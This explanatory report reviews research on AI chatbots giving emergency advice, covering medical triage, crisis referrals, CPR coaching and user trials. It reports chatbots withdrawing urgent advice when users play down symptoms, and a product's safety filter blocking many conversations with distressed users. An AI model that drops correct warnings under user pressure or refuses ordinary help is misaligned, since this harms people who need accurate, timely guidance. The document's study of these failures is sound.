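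Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models have trouble choosing words even for exact probabilities. Training may help. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge poorly by default, but that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B improved its hedging.

Models may also contain better information about their uncertainty than they express. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models on 2,522 questions from American medical licensing exams. The models' stated confidence was nearly always high and was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. The probability a model internally assigned to its chosen answer was a much better guide. For GPT-4o, this probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 87% of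 the time, compared with about 70% for stated confidence.

### What training cannot supply

Even a well-trained model may not know whether the husband's chance of a heart attack is 1% or 5%, because estimating it requires details his wife may not mention and studies of people at home, very few of which exist. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* reports that a Duke University team studying 11,000 real health conversations found that people often ask leading questions that assume a diagnosis. Training can teach a model to question that assumption, but it can't supply facts missing from the message.

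In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that models ranked cases well by urgency but that most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. They suggest choosing the cutoff from cases that experts have reviewed. If a model estimates a 10% risk for patients whose real risk is 2%, a developer can still find the estimate above which the model should send people to hospital. The model can use its estimate this way to decide what to recommend, but it shouldn't tell the patient that the risk is 10%.

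Developers also rarely learn what happens to people after a chatbot advises them. Band and colleagues used trivia questions partly because tracing how an answer affects a real decision is so hard. A hospital may discover that a chatbot sent someone in needlessly, but if the chatbot tells a man to stay home, the company usually won't find out whether he survived. Surveying users would help, but it would miss those who died.

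Measuring such small risks requires following many people. If a company followed 600 people who had sent similar messages and stayed home, and none had an emergency, it could be about 95% confident that their risk was below 0.5%. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this for common complaints if enough people agreed to take part and someone traced those who didn't answer. It would be much harder for rare symptoms, or for fires and floods, where every situation is somewhat different.

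### Purpose-built assistants and general models

A company that builds an emergency or triage assistant can put its guidelines in the prompt, without retraining the model. Yamin and colleagues tested a simple version of this on the cases from the ChatGPT Health study. They told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The share of clear emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

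Other models responded less predictably. Claude models shifted in the right direction but less than Yamin and colleagues had asked them to, and some smaller models barely changed unless they reasoned first. All the clear emergencies in the test were asthma or ketoacidosis cases, a weakness it shared with the original study.

The WhatsApp chatbots needed more than a better prompt. In Kenya, the chatbot at first held firm in only two of nine scenarios in which users played down their symptoms, but it held firm in all nine after several rounds of changes. Mittal and colleagues traced some of the failures to the software around the model. Training the model would not have fixed two of these failures. In one, the chatbot raised a concern about dangerously high blood pressure after birth, and the software closed the conversation when the user politely replied. In the other, a mother reported voices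 telling her to harm her baby, and the software sent her message to the main menu.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An AI model played the users, another graded the answers, and in the early rounds the Kenyan chatbot carried information over from one imaginary patient to the next. Mittal and Mundhra also work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing tool. In South Africa, the revised chatbot stopped agreeing that the child with signs of meningitis could wait until morning, but it never advised anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon.

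A purpose-built assistant can pass a conversation to a nurse, use local emergency numbers and run a fixed check for symptoms that always need urgent care. But it helps only the people who have it, and a woman whose husband has a tight chest will probably ask whatever assistant is already on her phone. Training the general model to handle emergencies would reach her and people using the many products built on that model. This is also riskier, because a mistake would spread just as widely and could affect conversations unrelated to emergencies. The general model should therefore learn the basics, such as giving the urgent instruction first and not withdrawing it under pressure, while purpose-built assistants add local details and human backup.

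Both kinds of assistant also need to recognize when to change their advice. After the fixes, the Kenyan chatbot kept telling the pregnant woman to go to hospital even when she said her midwife disagreed. That was probably right, since a baby that has moved less all day needs checking urgently. But a model trained never to back down could also ignore reassuring evidence. Its training should include pairs of user replies such as "He says he feels better now" and "The paramedics have done a heart tracing and blood tests, and they say he can stay home." Only the second is a good reason to stop urging him to go to hospital.

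## Testing the advice and what people do with it

The man with the tight chest gets help only if the assistant gives the right answer, his wife understands it, and she calls an ambulance in time. Researchers can test each of these steps separately, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the other two.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an assistant gives the right answer in 95% of emergencies, that 80% of the people who get a right answer understand it, and that 60% of those who understand it act in time. Then 46% of people would get the right advice and follow it in time. Raising the share of right answers to 99% would lift that figure to 48%, while getting 70% of those who understand the answer to act in time would lift it to 53%. Most tests of AI models measure only whether the answer is right, because researchers can run them without recruiting users. The Mount Sinai test of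 ChatGPT Health and Jackson and colleagues' study of words like "rare" both worked this way.

### How doctors' rubrics grade an answer

The best-known test of medical answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations in many languages, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it, according to OpenAI Forum's *Introducing HealthBench*. Each conversation has its own rubric of criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as getting a fact right or escalating appropriately, and carries positive or negative points. The Decoder reports that there are 48,000 criteria in total, and that GPT-4.1, which grades the answers, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

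Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's seven themes. The conversations in this theme include clear emergencies, cases that are emergencies only if some further fact is true, and non-emergencies, so graders can catch needless alarms as well as missed emergencies.

In September 2024, doctors could still improve AI models' answers on HealthBench by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' answers. This is weak evidence that doctors give worse advice, because doctors seldom write long replies to strangers, and the rubric favors longer answers by mostly rewarding what an answer includes.

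OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, has less to do with emergencies. It covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, which *HealthBench Professional* lists as advice on patients' care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each example. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 outside it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and physicians 43.7.

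These scores are low partly by design. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 48 therefore doesn't mean that the model fails half of clinicians' ordinary requests, and it is very weak evidence of how the model would answer a frightened wife.

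A rubric can also penalize clutter. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives an assistant the lowest score for conversational quality if its answers are so long that they hide key information or so brief that they seem dismissive. But the grader has to judge the pattern across the whole conversation, so an assistant that mentioned the ambulance only at the end of a long first answer could make up for it with concise replies later, after the husband had gone to bed. A test for emergencies should grade the first answer separately.

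### What DistressBench found about referrals

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, used rubrics to test 25 models on 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. A model drafted most of the rubrics, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria and added many of their own, bringing the total to 6,901. Three AI judges voted on whether each reply met each criterion.

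*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, TIME's report on the study (Nix, 2026), describes chatbots as good at spotting distress but likely to "frequently fail to refer users to resources". Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it then missed at least one action that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service or suggesting a safety step. This figure is not the share of conversations without a referral, because a model could give the number of a crisis line and still count as a failure.

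Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures. In 77% of them, the model had named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 18%, the model didn't suggest any way to get human help in its final reply, and in 5.5% it didn't suggest any in the whole conversation. If the sample is typical, models gave no referral in about 1.9% (0.055 × 35.3%) of the conversations where they had recognized the crisis, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 3%.

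That is much better than 35%, but it leaves out the conversations in which a model missed part of the crisis. Judging by Rein and colleagues' counts, this happened in roughly a third of the conversations. Some of those misses may be matters of taste, since the clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply has to name the person's distress or can acknowledge it implicitly. The strongest model missed an action in 15.9% of the crises it recognized, and the weakest in 69.6%.

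Overall, the best model earned 88.4% of the available points and the median model 71.4%. The median model earned 94.5% of the points for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% for avoiding moralizing, but only 46.0% for de-escalation, which means helping the person step back from the danger. Scores hardly changed with urgency, at 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it.

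Longer replies scored higher. The top model's median reply had 747 words, which takes about three minutes to read, and correcting for length moved the model from first place to seventh. The correction may be too harsh, because useful content such as the name of a crisis line also adds words. The instructions for drafting the rubrics required a disclaimer criterion for every conversation, and the median model earned 8.3% of those points. Part of the models' shortfall may not matter, since a disclaimer on every answer does little to help people tell good answers from bad ones.

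The judges graded only the last reply in each conversation. In 21% of the sampled failures from longer conversations, the model had offered a way to get help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Rein and colleagues reason that users experience the reply in front of them. But someone who read a crisis number two minutes ago can scroll up to it, so some of these failures are less serious than the grades suggest.

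The most useful result for developers explains why models lose points. The researchers showed models a reply that met a criterion they had failed and asked which message was better to send. For 85% of the lost points, the models did not prefer the reply that met the criterion, though they could identify that reply once they had read the criterion. When the missing item was a referral or other practical help, 39.4% of their explanations defended leaving it out. More medical knowledge would not fix this problem or ChatGPT Health's similar errors on asthma, where it recognized the warning sign but judged that the patient could wait.

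One product sometimes gave no reply. Its safety filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have passed all of the blocked conversations.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better when the crisis is obvious, but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as requests for stories or roleplay about suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test built with more than 80 licensed experts that also covers everyday worries. Including these ordinary cases should help reveal false alarms.

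### CPR instructions from Siri to ChatCPR

In 2023, researchers asked four voice assistants eight questions about CPR. Popular Science's *Don't ask Siri and Alexa for CPR instructions* reports that only 34% of the answers gave any instructions and fewer than a third suggested calling emergency services. The researchers advised people to call emergency services rather than ask a voice assistant, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. Those assistants mostly looked up answers to set questions, so the result is of little use for judging today's models.

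In May 2026, Nimit Desai and colleagues published a test with much more favorable results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, they first gave simulated cardiac arrest scenarios to general models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Llama and Mixtral. The patients ranged from toddlers to old people, and the situations from drowning to collapsing on a run. The researchers scored the models' instructions on two checklists, one for basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, and the other for steps that improve survival further, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

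The team then used dispatchers' training materials and research on resuscitation to build ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches people through CPR. They revised it repeatedly to fix specific failures. Finally, they compared what dispatchers had said in recordings of 12 real 911 calls with what ChatCPR would have said.

| Who gave the instructions | Setting | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|---|
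| General models | Simulated cases | 90% (79–97%) | 70% (61–75%) |
| ChatCPR | Simulated cases | 100% | 100% |
| Human dispatchers | 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR | The same 12 calls | 100% | 99% |

Gemini scored lowest on the basic steps, and Grok and Claude scored highest. ChatCPR's perfect score on the simulated cases is not surprising, because its developers had used its failures on such cases to improve it. The 12 calls are a fairer test because they were a separate set. ChatCPR won all 12 comparisons, but with so few calls, its true win rate could plausibly be as low as three in four.

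The university's headline still overstates the evidence. ChatCPR gave more complete instructions than the dispatchers did, but it didn't guide any callers. The callers on the recordings were responding to a human, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would mishear ChatCPR, argue with it or drop the phone because of what it said. A dispatcher may also have skipped a step for a reason, for example because the caller was already doing it.

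Completeness is also a doubtful goal when the listener is under stress. Students in the Thai simulation reported less mental effort with the shorter script, but the longer one could easily score higher on a checklist. The simulated calls in Spain showed that people may not press as deep as they are told to.

Desai, Ayers and Horvat acknowledge most of this in *ChatCPR* (2026), an interview with MedicalResearch.com. They call for trials with real callers to find out whether the system gets compressions started sooner and improves survival. They also want to know how panicked people would use it when children are screaming nearby. They envision people asking for help through Siri or another phone assistant, because someone whose hands are on a patient's chest can't scroll through an app.

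The checklist scores also don't measure how ChatCPR would answer the son who was afraid of breaking his father's ribs. Some dispatcher training guides advise promising callers that they won't hurt the patient, so a system built from such guides could have learned to make the same false promise. The team has released the whole system for anyone to use and study, so developers can easily check how it answers, and they should do so before building ChatCPR into a product.

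### What people did with the models' advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can use the medical knowledge in language models. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. The ten scenarios, which doctors helped write, ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them either one of three chatbots or their usual source, which for most people was a search engine. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ (Free Malaysia Today, *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, 2026).

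| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The model could nearly always name a relevant condition, but about two-thirds of the people using it failed to name one.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users who typed too little or left out the most relevant symptoms. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not how often they came or exactly where they were. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones. The participant had all of these details in writing but didn't know which ones mattered,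 and a doctor would have asked about the missing ones.

The models also failed to act on information that participants gave them. Two participants with the same scenario reported a bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o sent that person to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller. A stiff neck with a severe headache and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, so GPT-4o should have sent both people for urgent care. Andrew Bean, the lead author, draws the lesson that very small words make very big differences, but the added details should not have been needed here.

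The last loss came after users received the answer. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) explain in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that the chatbots often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. Some people also misunderstood the advice or ignored it. This supports putting one clear action first, so that people don't have to pick it out from several recommendations.

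In the table, the share who named a relevant condition was about 60 percentage points lower for people using the models than for the models alone, but the share who chose the right action was only about 12 points lower. The action matters more to the wife of the man with chest pain, because she can call an ambulance without naming his illness. The models alone chose the wrong action 44% of the time, even when given all the facts, so better communication alone would have left most of people's errors about what to do. These figures count both missed emergencies and needless caution as errors, so they don't show how many people would have come to harm.

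OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it has phased out the tested model and that newer ones make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. It also said that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean also wants chatbots to ask more questions, which should help people with gallstones. For a possible heart attack, though, a chatbot should still give the instruction before it asks questions.

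Bean and colleagues also tried to predict the failures without recruiting people, but neither multiple-choice medical questions nor conversations with simulated users predicted how real users would fare. Much recent testing, including Transluce's study and Mittal and colleagues' work on the WhatsApp chatbots, depends on simulated users. Such tests can still expose faults. If a chatbot withdraws its advice to go to hospital when a simulated user complains, developers should fix that whether or not real users complain in the same way. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence of how a chatbot will perform in practice, because real people will leave out facts that the simulated users supplied.

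Participants in the trial responded to imaginary cases, and Ethan Goh, who leads an AI research network at Stanford University, told the *New York Times* that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Participants were also calm, and they reported a decision without having to carry it out. Someone who correctly answers "go to hospital" in a survey may still not go in a real emergency, for example because a family member talks them out of it.

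### What a lawsuit or a rescue can show

News stories cover everything from the AI's answer to what the person did. The Florida man's lawsuit reported by CBS News and the father's stroke described by TechRadar are more vivid than a checklist score, but neither is much use for judging how safe ChatGPT is.

By the earlier rough estimate, 400,000 people a day might ask ChatGPT about an urgent problem. If it gave dangerous advice to 0.1% of them, 400 people a day would receive it. If the rate were 10%, 40,000 would. In both cases, there would likely be lawsuits, as well as more rescues than journalists could report. One lawsuit and one rescue are therefore almost no evidence of whether an assistant is good or terrible.

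These cases also don't show what would have happened without the AI's advice. The Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment, but he might have waited anyway, and the stroke patient's family might have called for help without ChatGPT. The cases that reach the public are also a skewed sample, because a grateful family can tell a reporter what happened, but when someone dies alone after an assistant has told them to rest, perhaps nobody ever learns that they asked.

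Unlike a news story, a lawsuit can lead a court to order the company to produce the conversation. Researchers could then see what the man typed, what ChatGPT answered and whether its advice changed when he played down his symptoms. Until a court has examined that record, his account is one side of a dispute.

A single case can disprove a claim that something works for everyone. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, examined a tool that translates text messages between callers and dispatchers at a 911 center in Ohio. Its promoters advertised 55 languages and told residents that they could text 911 in their native language. Two of the researchers visited in September 2025 with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali, and both speakers had trouble with the tool.

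The tool handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The colleague who tested it wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the symbols he needed. Someone hiding from an attacker would be even less likely to find them. Texts in non-Latin scripts also got through on only one phone network.

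The software company had given the center no evaluation data. The tool's stated aim was to speed up responses to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did. Dispatchers usually couldn't read the original message, and the person texting didn't know that a machine was translating, so neither could easily notice an error.

Two testers can't establish an error rate, and Court and colleagues don't report that anyone came to harm. The center's staff also prefer voice calls to texts, and the center has human interpreters for calls. But two speakers showed in one afternoon that "in your native language" was untrue for many people, and the company could have found this out before the launch. Court and colleagues want the system to tell texters about the machine translation. They accept that a wordy notice might slow or confuse people in an emergency, and say researchers should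 measure whether it does.

### Fires, floods and earthquakes

The evidence on emergencies outside medicine is more scattered. CalMatters checked the California fire agency's chatbot with questions about preparing for a fire rather than escaping one. The wildfire and tornado experiments tested how people respond to maps, numbers and colors, but did not involve an AI assistant. Robinette and colleagues' smoke experiment came closest to a real emergency, but the adviser was a robot that gave directions by pointing. None of these studies tested an assistant's written or spoken advice on people trying to escape a fire or flood.

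Even testing whether the answer is right is harder for these dangers, because the right answer can change quickly. A medical vignette can have one agreed answer, but the right advice about a wildfire at 6 p.m. may be deadly at 7. Testers could replay the official warnings from a past disaster minute by minute and ask an assistant the same question at each stage. For the July 2025 tsunami, they could ask "Is Hawaii safe?" before the warning, during it and after officials had lifted it. They should grade each answer by what officials knew at that minute, not by how the day ended. An assistant that said "yes" after the warning but before the waves arrived would fail, even if the waves turned out to be small.

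Testers could also use such a replay to check consistency, by sending each question in ten wordings, some calm and some terrified, and counting how often the instruction changed. If two neighbors get opposite advice within minutes of each other, at least one of them has good reason to stop trusting it.

### A trial of wording in a staged emergency

None of this research shows which truthful sentence gets a frightened person to act fastest, or whether an untruth would work better. Researchers could test this by staging an emergency and randomly assigning the wording each participant hears. They could recruit adults who have never learned CPR and who agree to a stressful exercise without knowing what it will be. Each participant would hear a shout, run into the next room and find a manikin on the floor, an actor playing a sobbing relative, and a phone with a voice assistant. Heart-rate monitors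 would show whether participants were under stress.

The assistant would give everyone the same instruction to start compressions. A computer would then randomly choose what it added:

- nothing about injury;
- "You won't hurt him";
- "You might crack a rib, and ribs heal. If his heart has stopped, he'll die without this."

The manikin would make a cracking sound after 30 compressions. The researchers would record when the participant started compressions, whether they stopped at the crack and for how long, and whether they were still pressing after five minutes. Researchers who measured only the start would wrongly favor "You won't hurt him" if it led people to start five seconds sooner but then stop for thirty seconds.

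Straight afterwards, participants would estimate how many people out of 100 break a rib from chest compressions when their heart has stopped, and how many do when it is still beating, where the known figure is about 2 in 100. Their answers would show how far each sentence had distorted their beliefs. The researchers would then tell everyone the true figures. A month later, the same assistant would advise each participant about a new small risk, and the researchers would record who followed the advice and who checked it elsewhere first. This would measure trust by what people do, which is better than asking them to rate it from one to five.

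A second exercise could test how people respond to a small hazard risk. An actor with a tight chest would insist that he had heartburn, and the assistant would tell the participant to call an ambulance. One version would add "A heart attack is unlikely", another "About 2 in 100 people like him are having a heart attack", and a third "This is probably heartburn, but it could be a heart attack". To make the risk real within the exercise, the researchers could have the actor turn out to be having a heart attack in 1 in 50 scripts. They should also include cases with a risk of about 0.1%, in which the assistant advises staying at home. Otherwise, they might choose a wording that frightens everyone into calling.

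The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose half of the people who hear one sentence start compressions within a minute, and a better sentence would raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 385 people per group, or 1,155 for all three sentences. That is fewer than Bean and colleagues recruited online, but far more than the 42 students in the Thai simulation. Each participant would also need a room, an actor and a manikin.

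The choice of participants matters even more. Only 8.5% of the callers in the Scottish study said they were afraid of doing harm. If the sentence helps only people with that fear, a 10-point improvement among them would be less than one point across all participants, and the trial would need more than 54,000 people per group to detect it. Researchers should therefore recruit people who say beforehand that they would be afraid of hurting someone. Surveys suggest that such people are easy to find.

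Doing compressions on a manikin is different from doing them on a spouse, and people who know they are in a study may behave better than they would at home, so the sentence that worked best would need a further trial in real calls. A dispatch center could have its software show dispatchers one of two replies whenever a caller says they are afraid of doing harm. Since some centers already teach "you won't hurt him" and nobody knows which sentence works better, neither group of patients would receive care known to be worse. Researchers could use the call recordings to measure when compressions began.

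Health services have randomized AI tools on a large scale before. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomly assigned clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with an AI assistant (52 officers) or without one (51). The trial included 9,702 patient visits over about 12 weeks and lost only 90 to follow-up. That assistant advised professionals in clinics, though. Following up with people who called about a cardiac arrest would be much harder, because most of them will be bereaved.

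Emergency calls would also take far longer to collect. Detecting the same 10-point difference between two sentences would take about 770 frightened callers. If 8.5% of callers express the fear, researchers would need about 9,000 cardiac arrest calls, or roughly three years of Scotland's resuscitations. Measuring survival directly would be impractical. If the better sentence saved a full minute and raised survival from 10% to 11%, the trial would need about 29,500 frightened callers, which would take Scotland more than a century to collect. Researchers would instead have to measure the time to the first compression and estimate the lives saved from what doctors already know about how delay affects survival.
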